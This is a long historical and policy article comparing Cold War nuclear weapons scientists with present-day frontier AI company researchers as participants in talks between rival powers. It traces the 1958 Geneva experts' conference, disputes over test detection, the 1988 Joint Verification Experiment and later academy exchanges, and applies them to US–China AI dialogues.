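# Company AI researchers and state weapons scientists as participants in talks between rival powers

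## What a technical participant brings to talks between rivals

Technical participants are the scientists and engineers who take part when rival states discuss a dangerous technology. During the Cold War, American and Soviet nuclear weapons scientists advised their countries' negotiators, and in 1988 they measured the force of each other's test explosions. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI), a technology whose leading experts mostly work for private companies. Both periods raise the question of who in the talks can accurately describe the technology, and whom they represent.

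Technical experts at talks between rival powers have employers that limit what they may say abroad and have something to gain or lose from the talks. A nuclear weapons designer worked in a state-owned weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos in New Mexico or Arzamas-16, the secret city where Soviet scientists built their first atomic bomb. An AI expert today is more likely to work for a frontier company, a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or China's DeepSeek that trains models at or near the most capable level.

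### Three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who attends, and Track 1 talks are between officials. In September 2026, for example, US and Chinese officials discussed AI during a round of trade consultations, their first AI discussion under that arrangement, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Days later the two governments agreed to meet again in November and to open a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026) from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

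Track 1.5 talks are unofficial talks that include some officials. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, gives the example of the China–US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which two American policy institutes ran in turn from 2004 to 2019. Serving officials and military officers took part alongside retired officials and think-tank experts. Track 2 talks include only private experts. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) mentions one example, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring scientists together.

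In practice, the line between private and official participants is unclear. Jones points out in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that participants in Track 2 can be complete outsiders, people close to their governments, or even officials "acting in their private capacity". A professor who briefs a ministry after every meeting is formally a private expert, but the other side will probably treat that professor as more than that.

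How much weight a statement carries depends on the diplomatic track in which it is made. Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks lack the official weight of traditional diplomacy, as the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) explains, and this is much of their appeal. Samm Sacks, a scholar of Chinese technology who joined several Track 2 meetings on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people there speak more candidly and feel no need for a public consensus.

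Governments also use unofficial tracks to try out ideas. After China cut off military talks with the United States in 2022, American officials used Track 2 meetings to float proposals about how senior the participants in resumed talks should be and what the talks should cover. They then took those ideas back to the formal channel, according to an account given to NPR by Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on the US National Security Council at the time. The two presidents agreed to resume the talks in 2023. This method works only if officials on both sides are willing to take up the ideas. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a similar point about AI in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), saying that even a limited official dialogue matters because it shows that China's leaders have approved the conversation.

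### Four tests

Knowing the track of a meeting still leaves open whether a particular participant is any use in it. Four questions help to settle that:

1. Does this person know the technology?
2. May they disclose what they know?
3. Can they commit those who build it?
4. Will the other side believe them?

These tests of knowledge, permission, authority and credibility organize the evidence in this reference. Negotiators do not use them as a formal scheme, and someone who fails one or two can still do useful work.

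The Cold War record suggests that the tests do not always go together, and that the best-informed person may not be the one most worth hearing. Alexander Pavlovskii of Arzamas-16 used explosives to generate extremely strong magnetic fields, and Max Fowler was working on nearly the same problem at Los Alamos. Pavlovskii was an author on four papers submitted to a 1965 conference on the subject, but the Soviet authorities did not let him attend that conference or the next one, in 1979. The two men finally met in 1982. Fowler told the story in a round table of Los Alamos staff, Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996). He added that every Soviet nuclear scientist then had to claim to come from the Kurchatov Institute, a civilian institute in Moscow, so Pavlovskii could not name his real employer. The Americans did not learn where he worked until 1989.

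Scientists who had knowledge but no authority failed in a different way. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but disagreed about how to check the limit. From 1986 weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva to discuss methods. The Americans wanted to measure the shock wave with a cable buried beside the bomb, and the Soviets preferred to measure seismic waves. Don Eilers of Los Alamos, who had helped develop the cable method, recalled several two-week sessions over a year and a half in which the delegations did little except look at each other across the table. The talks progressed when the US secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister proposed full-scale negotiations in September 1987.

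The ministers could commit their governments but could not resolve a technical dispute about measuring explosions, so both governments sent senior weapons-laboratory specialists to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

Technical knowledge can make a participant less credible, because a person who knows enough to help could also use that knowledge to spy. Fowler said cheerfully that he and Pavlovskii had each been trying to get information out of the other. In *Interview with Troy Wade* (Leavitt, 2004), an American who took part in the 1988 negotiations recalls that both delegations included intelligence agents. The suspicion has carried over to AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former US officials who recommend talks with Beijing partly because the talks would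 give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Officials in Beijing who read that would have a reason to send people who know less.

### A weapons designer in 1988 and a safety researcher in 2026

Two imagined participants, one from each period, illustrate the results of the tests. The first is a Soviet or American weapons designer who takes part in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Teams from both countries measured one nuclear explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, to settle the dispute over the 1974 treaty.

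Weapons designers easily meet the requirement for technical knowledge. To measure explosive yield, the cable method times the shock wave as it travels through the rock beside the bomb. Converting the wave's speed into a yield requires a model of how the rock behaves under extreme pressure, and few people outside the weapons laboratories had spent their careers on this problem.

The state decides what a weapons scientist may share, and it permits little. American designers worked under the rules on Restricted Data, the legal category that makes nuclear weapons information secret unless the government releases it, and Soviet designers worked under secrecy at least as strict. Both governments wanted the experiment to succeed, so they specified fairly precisely what could be shared. The agreement also limited the recording equipment. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical group, shipped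 two oscilloscopes to Nevada that exceeded the permitted range and were fast enough to capture classified details of how the American device performed. Eilers thought Mikhailov merely wanted to show off good Soviet engineering. Specialists from the two sides later designed devices together to keep classified information out of the measuring cables.

Weapons designers lack authority of their own. Even to visit a Soviet laboratory in 1990, John Shaner of Los Alamos and three Livermore colleagues needed approvals from Washington, which they obtained with less than a week to spare. But this matters little, because the government that employs the designers has the authority they lack. It sits at the negotiating table and also owns the laboratory, the test site and the bomb, so once it signs, it can order the builders to comply.

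About 160 claims of cheating on the treaty were on file in Geneva, so credibility should have been the hardest problem. The experiment made the designer's honesty largely irrelevant because each side took its own measurements and the two sides exchanged data. The yields agreed within acceptable uncertainty at both sites, and the treaty was ratified in 1990.

The second participant is a safety researcher at an American frontier company in 2026, attending a Track 2 meeting with Chinese counterparts. This person studies how advanced models fail and how to test them, but knows much more about one company's models than about those built by its competitors or Chinese developers. Governments and security experts have other relevant knowledge. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an April 2026 meeting that started from the premise that each of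 these groups has only part of the relevant knowledge.

To get permission to take part, the researcher has to satisfy both the company and the government. The company will want to protect its trade secrets, commercially valuable information that the law protects only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) divide the government's worries into two. The first is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. The second is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a participant reveals how far a country or developer has progressed. Guest and Williams note that companies may share this second worry and hesitate to let employees attend.

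Talking only about safety does not remove the difficulty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, makes the model easier to steer and therefore safer, but also more useful, including to a rival. Guest and Williams conclude that plenty of lower-risk topics remain, such as how to assess risks before releasing a model, how to arrange outside audits, and which "red lines" developers should not cross. A researcher who keeps to these topics can be quite helpful about methods. The Chinese participants would presumably also like to know how capable the company's unreleased models are, but the researcher must not discuss that.

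The two cases differ most in authority. The researcher cannot commit the company, the company cannot commit its competitors, and none of them can commit the United States. A more senior company representative would not have much more authority. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the company had slowed its own AI development before and would do so again, but that promise covers only OpenAI. An American official's signature no longer settles the matter as it did in 1988, because Washington does not own the laboratories and would have to secure the companies' cooperation through law or agreement.

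It is also unclear whether anyone in Beijing would believe the researcher. Roytburg observes that OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, which customers can use but not download, and that the demanding safety regime they propose would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. The researcher may have no commercial motive, and the warnings may be correct. But when US companies pushed in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow the most advanced AI development, the idea was poorly received in China, according to NPR.

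An independent check would make the researcher's motives matter less, as it did for the designer, but AI is much harder to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that trained experts validated against objective standards. There is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept. Even a rival's general progress is hard to judge from outside. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts a secret Soviet nuclear test, which Western aircraft detected by filtering radioactive particles from the air, with DeepSeek's low-cost breakthroughs, which came as a shock.

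The comparison somewhat favors the designer, because by 1988 relations were thawing and the two governments had picked a problem that instruments could solve. A few years earlier, the same person would probably not have had permission to take part. When Evgenii Avrorin, a leading Soviet designer of hydrogen bombs, chaired a session at a conference in Kiev in 1987, a Russian friend told Shaner that six months earlier Avrorin could not have attended a meeting with foreigners.

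### State laboratories then, competing companies now

Put simply, nuclear weapons experts worked for states, in laboratories whose knowledge the state owned, while frontier AI experts mostly work for companies that compete with one another. Kissinger and Allison (2023) were early to draw this distinction, in *The Path to AI Arms Control*. Fujimoto and Benz summarise them as saying that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies drive AI and may give too little weight to national interests as they compete to lead. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describe AI as mainly the work of civilian engineers in private industry and research organisations.

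The contrast between company AI researchers and state weapons scientists is broadly right, and it explains why authority and permission have become so much harder to arrange. Taken literally, though, it misdescribes the Cold War, because private firms helped build American nuclear weapons from the beginning, under government contract.

Many of the scientists who dealt with the other side also came from outside the weapons laboratories. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is three physicists' account of their own part in these dealings in the 1980s. Roald Sagdeev ran a Soviet space research institute, Frank von Hippel chaired the Federation of American Scientists, and Thomas Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. In May 1986 Cochran proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy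 of Sciences jointly run earthquake-measuring stations around both countries' nuclear test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the academy and an adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, sought his government's approval over a weekend and signed. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan that July, eighteen months before the first official US delegation entered the test site itself. The seismologists knew less about bombs than any weapons designer, but they could measure ground vibrations without knowing bomb secrets.

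Companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, but their staff are not necessarily the people who take part in the talks. Officials conduct the Track 1 talks. The Track 2 participants who described their experience to NPR in September 2026 included Beran (by then a former diplomat), a retired Air Force general, and scholars from universities and policy institutes.

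## 1945 to 1963: weapons scientists at the table and the firms behind them

American companies worked on nuclear weapons from the start, but none of them owned what their staff learned there. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the weapons program under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and created a category of secret information called Restricted Data. This covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the fissionable material in them, and using that material to generate power. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it was secret as soon as someone produced it, even if no official had stamped it. It stayed secret until the Commission decided it could be safely published.

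Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to let private firms build and run nuclear power stations, but it kept weapons design secret. The Atomic Energy Commission could still release data if it judged that publication posed no undue risk to defense. A scientist who thought a fact was harmless could ask for its release, but the government made the decision.

The Soviet Union achieved much the same result by administrative means. From 1953 a ministry with the deliberately dull name of Medium Machine Building ran its weapons program. The program's designers lived and worked in closed cities such as Arzamas-16, which outsiders needed a pass to enter and public maps left out.

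In the United States, contractors did much of the nuclear weapons work. Du Pont built the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, General Electric took it over in 1946, and Du Pont later ran another at Savannah River in South Carolina. Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The University of California managed the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, which designed the bombs. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T, managed Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineered the parts around the nuclear core.

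The weapons knowledge these firms held was still not commercial. The government owned the plants and was the only lawful customer. The law also barred patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons, and Restricted Data rules applied as strictly to a Western Electric engineer as to a civil servant. Companies could gain experience and standing in Washington from the work, so they had some interests of their own. But they could not sell a bomb design to anyone else or withhold it from the government on the ground that a competitor might see it.

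### The Conference of Experts

This system had its first serious diplomatic trial in Geneva in 1958, almost by accident. In April President Eisenhower twice proposed by letter that technical experts from East and West study how to police arms control measures, the second time with a nuclear test ban specifically in mind. The State Department sent the second letter without consulting the AEC or the Defense Department. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, surprised most policymakers in Washington by accepting on May 9, according to Jacobson and Stein (1966), who interviewed Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved for their history *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*.

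The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. Governments gave a group of scientists its own negotiating task there, for the first time according to Jacobson and Stein. Scientists had previously advised diplomats, and some had begun to discuss the bomb with the other side on their own initiative at the mainly academic Pugwash conferences.

The chief Western delegate, James Fisk, was a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, whose corporate group also ran Sandia. He had been the AEC's director of research in 1947 and 1948 and sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee. The United States also sent Robert Bacher, a fellow committee member and physics professor at the California Institute of Technology, and Ernest Lawrence, director of the University of California Radiation Laboratory, which included Livermore. Britain sent William Penney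 and John Cockcroft, both connected with its Atomic Energy Authority, and France and Canada sent one scientist each. The American advisers included Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University, Harold Brown of Livermore, Carson Mark of Los Alamos, and several of the people who ran the secret American system for detecting foreign tests.

Washington chose these people partly for their opinions. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, wanted Edward Teller of Livermore, a passionate opponent of a test ban, but met so much resistance that he proposed Lawrence instead. Fisk had a reputation for neutrality on a ban. Lawrence fell seriously ill during the conference. The other Livermore scientists in the delegation kept in frequent touch with Teller by cable and telephone.

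The Soviet team was probably less academic than it looked. Its leader, Yevgeni Fedorov, directed an institute of applied geophysics and had belonged to the Communist Party since 1938. Its other scientists included the Nobel laureate N. N. Semenov, the physicist I. Ye. Tamm, and M. A. Sadovsky, a seismologist who had apparently worked for some time on the Soviet detection system. The team also included Semen Tsarapkin, a leading Soviet diplomat. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he had a large part in deciding the Eastern position. The American delegation's diplomats were three junior advisers, one of them 28.

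Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the American experts to treat their job as purely scientific and technical. He said publicly that he did not "anticipate that there will be any need for political guidance." The experts were to seek a common understanding of how to detect a nuclear explosion, work out what each method could and could not do, and outline possible systems for policing a ban.

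The U.S. delegation left for Geneva without instructions on how large a secret test the United States could accept missing. Such guidance was essential because no affordable network could detect every explosion. Various scientists had urged the administration to settle on a figure, but it did not.

The Soviet delegates wanted a promise that testing would stop if the experts succeeded. Scoville, an adviser in the American delegation, writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the two sides maneuvered over this for two days, until the Soviets asked for a day's delay, obviously to get instructions, and then gave way. Fisk kept to technical questions until the end. Villard's *Telegram Denuc 163 From Geneva* reports that in mid-August Fedorov pleaded for the report to recognize that East and West needed "parity" in the body governing the control system, and Fisk answered that he could not discuss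 it under any circumstances.

### How many posts, and for what size of bomb

An explosion in the air can be detected by its sound waves, radio pulse and radioactive debris, and the experts settled most of their differences about these. Underground tests were much harder to identify. If the debris stays buried, only seismic waves escape, and earthquakes produce those too. The best clue was the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes the ground outward on all sides, so every seismograph should register a push first, whereas an earthquake usually pulls the ground inward in some directions.

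The experts drew almost all their conclusions about underground tests from one American explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957 (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). The AEC had set it up to see whether weapons could be tested without fallout, and it had few instruments.

More data might have helped, but neither government would let its scientists say how well its detection system worked. The Western side mostly used figures from tests that were already public, and the Soviet side mostly offered theory. Fedorov once broke this pattern to win an argument. The AEC had announced 14 explosions in that summer's Pacific tests, but Fedorov declared that Soviet stations had detected 32, and he gave the time of each. The Americans had planned and attempted 32, but two had failed to go off, so they had to conclude that the Soviet Union had learned of the tests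 some other way, perhaps by listening to radio traffic from American ships. Fedorov's claim damaged his own case and gave away a hint about Soviet intelligence.

Some seemingly scientific disputes were really about access. The West wanted to collect radioactive debris by aircraft because aircraft had supplied good early samples, but the Soviets insisted for weeks that ground stations were enough. Scoville thought the Soviet position was technically unsound and attributed it to fear of spy flights. The compromise allowed a country's own aircraft to make occasional flights over its territory, along routes set in advance and with foreign observers on board. This was the only wording that the Western scientists sent to Washington for approval.

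The number of control posts depended on how small an underground explosion the network had to identify. Fedorov first proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two young Americans, Brown and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, then calculated that identifying nine in ten underground explosions of one kiloton would take about 650 posts. On August 5 Penney presented a third system, which relaxed the requirement to about five kilotons.

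| System | Control posts | Performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | By a Western estimate, would identify 5% of 1-kiloton, 50% of 5-kiloton and 90% of 20-kiloton explosions |
| Brown and Latter's calculation | About 650 | Would identify 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
| Agreed system | 160 to 170 on land, about 10 ships | Would recognize as natural about 90% of earthquakes the size of a 5-kiloton explosion, but few of those the size of 1 kiloton |

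Over the next few days, Fisk tried desperately to find out from Washington whether Penney's system carried an acceptable risk, but he got no answer. He had suggested that the report describe all three systems and leave the choice to governments, but Fedorov would only consider a report with one. On August 11 the two sides agreed on a system much like Penney's, and it stayed the basis of the negotiations for the next three years.

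A telephone company's research executive, leading a group of professors and laboratory staff, had in effect decided how much risk of cheating the United States would accept, though none of them had the authority to do so. Their report formally committed nobody, but on August 22, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on it and to stop American tests for a year once talks began.

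The report had weaknesses. It estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look like underground explosions of about five kilotons. It provided for inspectors to visit suspicious sites but said little about how the inspections would work. It also recommended no method for detecting tests at very high altitude, because neither side had offered any data. The United States set off two large nuclear devices high over the Pacific on August 1 and 12, while the experts were still meeting.

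### The data change

In October 1958, just before its one-year halt began, the United States fired two more useful underground shots in Nevada: Logan, at 5 kilotons, and Blanca, at 19. After comparing them with Rainier, American seismologists cut their estimate of Rainier's seismic magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, this meant that an explosion of a given size could be mistaken for several times as many earthquakes as before. The first push of the seismic wave had also turned out weaker than expected, and stations would need a clearer signal to be sure of its direction.

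A panel under Lloyd Berkner, the president of Associated Universities, calculated how this affected the Geneva system. At five kilotons and above, the agreed network would leave about 1,500 earthquakes a year unidentified worldwide, instead of 20 to 100. At 20 kilotons and above, it would leave about 60, so it would perform there roughly as well as the experts had promised at five. The panel thought that better equipment and methods could reduce the 1,500 to 300.

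American diplomats gave the new findings to the Soviet delegation on January 5, 1959. They didn't propose a response because officials doubted that the agencies in Washington could agree on a reasonable one. Eisenhower had insisted on telling the truth, and opponents of a ban would probably have leaked the data anyway. The Soviets suspected a trick, and Tsarapkin, who by then led their negotiating team, accused the Americans of looking for an excuse to send ten times as many inspection teams.

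Two Soviet scientists replied in *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the revision to Rainier's magnitude fell within the margin of experimental error. They were right, because estimates in that range could be off by 0.4 either way. The American scientists who first briefed the Western negotiators on the data had thought the same and did not consider the revision very significant.

Later research made detection look easier again. By 1962 the United States estimated that the Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, down from an earlier estimate of 600 based on records from 1932 and 1936. Scientists also found that seismographs were five or ten times more sensitive in deep holes. These findings partly vindicated the Soviet experts, who had always said that detection would get easier, although they had said it for political reasons and with little data.

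The experts of 1958 did honest work with the data they had. But they, and even more the governments that sent them, were wrong to base a precise international agreement on data from a single explosion. Scientists expect to revise a figure when a second measurement comes in, but a negotiator for the other side will see a revision that requires more inspections as a new demand.

### Teller's interest and Bethe's reply

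State scientists had nothing to sell, but they could still have a stake in a test ban. Teller became director of the Livermore laboratory after Lawrence's death, and a ban would have restricted its work. Officials in Washington understood that the laboratories had something at stake. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* has an attached 1958 report for the National Security Council, whose contents list includes a heading for a test ban's effects on the weapons laboratories, next to others on Soviet espionage and the military balance.

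Teller gave different reasons. He thought new nuclear weapons would mainly benefit the West, and he deeply distrusted the Soviet Union. In a 1958 book with Albert Latter of RAND, he compared a test ban to Prohibition, under which honest people obey and bootleggers prosper. As Jacobson and Stein remark, these attitudes had little to do with science. The case shows that a scientist on the public payroll can go into a technical question already wanting a particular answer, though nothing in Jacobson and Stein's account shows that Teller opposed the ban to protect Livermore's budget.

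After the Geneva conference, Teller asked scientists at Livermore and RAND to look for ways to cheat the control system. Some of their ideas were fanciful, such as setting off a bomb inside an expandable container built like a lung. Albert Latter found one that worked in theory, which he called decoupling. A bomb that explodes in tightly packed rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. If it explodes in the middle of a large enough cavity, the pressure falls before it reaches the walls, so the rock flexes and springs back instead of breaking, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves.

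He estimated that it could weaken the signal by a factor of 300, which would make a 10-kiloton bomb look like about 33 tons of TNT. The agreed network had little chance of identifying an explosion that small. The hole would have to be a sphere 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground. Digging it would mean secretly removing about 24 million cubic feet of rock, which many scientists doubted was possible or affordable.

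Bethe's response to Latter's theory is the best defense of the state system. Bethe had argued in a paper at Geneva that decoupling could not work. But when the President's Science Advisory Committee heard Latter's theory in January 1959, Bethe, a member, immediately saw that it was important and accepted it in general terms. He calculated a larger effect than Latter did, a factor of 700. Yet he kept arguing that the United States could devise an effective control system, and he publicly disagreed with Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who had evaluated the new test data, about how good the temporary measuring stations in Nevada had been.

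Bethe could do this because the government held the evidence and had cleared scientists with opposing views to see it. He could check Latter's calculation, so the argument moved on to whether anyone could dig the hole. Bethe and Teller did not disagree about everything. In the spring of 1958 Bethe had agreed that the United States would gain important military advantages from finishing its planned tests. Teller's motives mattered less when somebody who disagreed with him could inspect the same numbers. A competitor's scientists cannot inspect a company's test results if the company keeps them to itself.

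This check worked only for people inside the system. The government kept Latter's paper secret for most of 1959, partly because it feared showing the Soviet Union how to cheat. The Berkner panel's published findings said that decoupling could weaken signals "by a factor of ten or more", although its members had heard estimates of 300 and 700. Jacobson and Stein call that understatement grossly misleading. In public, skeptics of the treaty had to argue from the new earthquake data, although decoupling worried them far more, and supporters could not respond to the decoupling argument.

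Experiments did not settle the matter either. In early 1960 the AEC set up a program to test decoupling, but it ran short of money, and by September 1965 nobody had carried out a decoupled nuclear explosion.

The scientists who found that detection was difficult had a professional stake in that finding, since it supported the case for more research. The Berkner panel, whose 14 members included eight geophysicists and employees of Sandia and of the private firms Texas Instruments and the Geotechnical Corporation, recommended spending more than $52 million over two years. The government's detection program, Project Vela, received about $51 million in its first two fiscal years and transformed seismology. The money was probably well spent, since the experts did need better data.

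### Scientists fail to agree, and diplomats narrow the treaty

The Americans presented Latter's theory to Soviet scientists at a second technical meeting in Geneva, which began in November 1959. Fisk again led the American delegation, which included Bethe, Albert Latter, and Richard Garwin of IBM. Fisk assured Fedorov that "our motives are purely technical". But the day before the meeting, Secretary of State Christian Herter had said that the United States would find it difficult to accept a complete ban if its scientists judged the instruments inadequate, so any finding that detection was hard would count against the treaty.

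Fedorov evidently had orders not to agree to any such finding. When Bethe and Latter explained decoupling, he replied that it was much like Latter's earlier contribution to the subject, the book with Teller. The remark was aimed at Latter's motives and did not address the physics. The Americans were puzzled. Wolfgang Panofsky of Stanford University said that the two sides just should not reach different conclusions after studying the same seismic data. The meeting ended with several basic disagreements unresolved.

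This left officials in Washington doubting for years that scientists could stay out of politics in such a political setting. By 1962 they no longer wanted joint technical meetings that produced an agreed report. They preferred to settle the facts inside the government first and then send distinguished scientists to Geneva to explain them informally to anyone willing to listen.

In March 1962 the negotiations moved to a committee of 18 countries, eight of which belonged to neither alliance. Of those eight, only Sweden had technical advisers permanently attached to its delegation. Within weeks the Swedish delegate reported no marked difference between American scientists and his own on what seismographs could detect. This helped the Americans because Sweden was neutral and had no nuclear weapons. Sweden's support was not wholly reassuring, though, because in 1963 the Swedish authorities arrested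 one of the country's disarmament specialists, Colonel Stig Wennerström, as a Soviet spy, and a court convicted him.

The eight countries proposed that a commission of scientists, possibly from nonaligned states, assess suspicious events. They deliberately left unclear whether a country could refuse to let the commission in, and the two sides spent months arguing about what the text meant. By then both sides accepted that instruments could register many underground explosions, but they disagreed about whether foreigners could come and inspect.

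The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in Moscow in August 1963 avoided the problem of monitoring underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. When American officials considered such a treaty the year before, they listed keeping the weapons laboratories active as one of its advantages. The scientists' work on monitoring was still useful. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, by Richards and Zavales, finds that all the most important technical issues in monitoring a comprehensive test ban came to light between 1958 and 1963. But the treaty that governments could agree on did not depend on resolving them.

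### Sharing a lock with the enemy

Secrecy rules also let the government share information deliberately. The usual example is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until somebody enters the right code, so that a thief or a rogue officer cannot use it alone. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on these locks during the Cold War, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). This served American interests, because good locks on Soviet weapons reduced the risk of an unauthorized launch that could kill Americans.

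Anyone making such a decision has to distinguish the idea of coded locks from their design. Telling a rival that the locks exist, and why a cautious government would want them, reveals very little, but a detailed design might help an enemy defeat the American version. A less obvious risk is that locks can make an arsenal more usable, because a government that trusts them may feel able to spread its weapons more widely or keep them readier to fire. RAND similarly warns that helping to make Chinese AI systems safer could also make them more capable. It suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to cooperate on technical work.

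A single government could weigh these considerations for permissive action links and act on its decision. It controlled the secret, no contractor stood to lose a market, and the engineers who understood the locks needed only its permission to talk. RAND adds that past contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation.

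## 1963 to 1999: from academy meetings to joint work between weapons laboratories

The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, and scientists who wanted tighter limits kept talking to the other side. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control*, Paul Doty of Harvard University chaired a Soviet-American Disarmament Study from 1963 to 1975, with money from the Ford Foundation. By the 1990s, American weapons scientists were visiting the institutes that designed Russian and Chinese bombs. The main arrangements after 1980 differed in who took part, who approved them and what the participants could reveal.

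| Arrangement | Who took part | Who approved it | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy meetings, from 1981 | Senior scientists and former government advisers | The US academy; the Soviet Communist Party's leadership | Personal opinions and public facts |
| Seismic stations, from 1986 | University seismologists and Soviet geophysicists | An American environmental group; the Soviet party leadership | Their own recordings of ground movement |
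| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Weapons-laboratory staff | Both governments, by signed agreement | Data on particular explosions, to each other |
| US–Russian laboratory program, from 1992 | Weapons-laboratory staff | Both governments, with much freedom for the laboratories | Basic science, and ways to keep warheads and materials safe |
| US–Chinese laboratory program, 1995 to 1998 | Weapons-laboratory and civilian staff | Both governments, with six US agencies supervising | Ways to guard nuclear materials and monitor treaties |

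### Private opinions, approved in advance

The US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in May 1980, a few months after the American side broke off meetings with Soviet scientists. Marvin Goldberger, president of the California Institute of Technology, led its sixteen members. They wanted to exchange views with Soviet scientists and pass recommendations to their governments without much publicity.

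Soviet academicians at these meetings were private experts only in a rather formal sense, because the Soviet Academy of Sciences needed the Communist Party leadership's permission to take part. On December 16, 1980, five secretaries of the party's Central Committee voted to allow preliminary talks in Moscow, according to the committee's top-secret *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (1980). They told the academy to submit its list of delegates and the delegates' instructions for the Central Committee to confirm, once the Foreign Ministry and the party's science department had agreed to both.

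The two groups began meeting in June 1981, and by early 1983 Richard Garwin had discussed a ban on antisatellite weapons with Velikhov at a meeting, according to Physics Today. The twelve Americans who went to Moscow in 1982 included Doty, Garwin and David Hamburg, a professor of health policy, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Soviets Pessimistic on Nuclear Arms Control* (1982).

The National Academy of Sciences (1986) marked its minutes of an April 1986 meeting in Washington "privileged," and they show what participants could actually say. Wolfgang Panofsky and Roald Sagdeev led the two delegations. Panofsky had directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a large laboratory that did basic physics and did not design weapons. The agenda included missile defense, biological weapons, and deep cuts in nuclear arsenals.

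Panofsky asked whether the Soviet Union wanted a way to tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones or would rather ban both. The official Soviet position was to ban only the nuclear ones. Kokoshin, a Soviet delegate, said he did not know how the negotiators in Geneva were handling the problem, but he personally thought both kinds should be banned. An official who said that would almost certainly have started a diplomatic incident or a negotiation.

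The discussion of chemical weapons was less promising. Doty said he had begun studying how to find undeclared stockpiles and saw no solution. A Soviet delegate, Ustinov, then described Gorbachev's latest proposal with great optimism, but Doty still asked how anyone could check for hidden stocks after a treaty. When Sagdeev asked Keeny, an American, for his opinion as a former negotiator, Keeny said he was not up to date. The biologist Joshua Lederberg suggested that a treaty might inspire more confidence if it left room for some cheating, since a country that still had defenses would not be helpless if the other side cheated.

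These people had access to political leaders, though they revealed no secrets and some no longer knew any recent ones. According to the National Academies, some of the Soviet scientists in the academy program were helping to shape Gorbachev's policies, and several of his academic advisers went with him to summits in Washington in 1987 and 1990. The party's control over the Soviet delegates made them less free, but it also made their remarks more informative, because somebody in power had agreed to let them speak.

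### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Academy's agreement with Cochran's environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), was more practical. The NRDC's head, Adrian DeWind, signed it with Velikhov in Moscow on May 28, 1986, according to Amramina and Pilipenko's *Советско-американский проект*. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, describes how a team from three American universities set up the first station near the Semipalatinsk test site on July 9.

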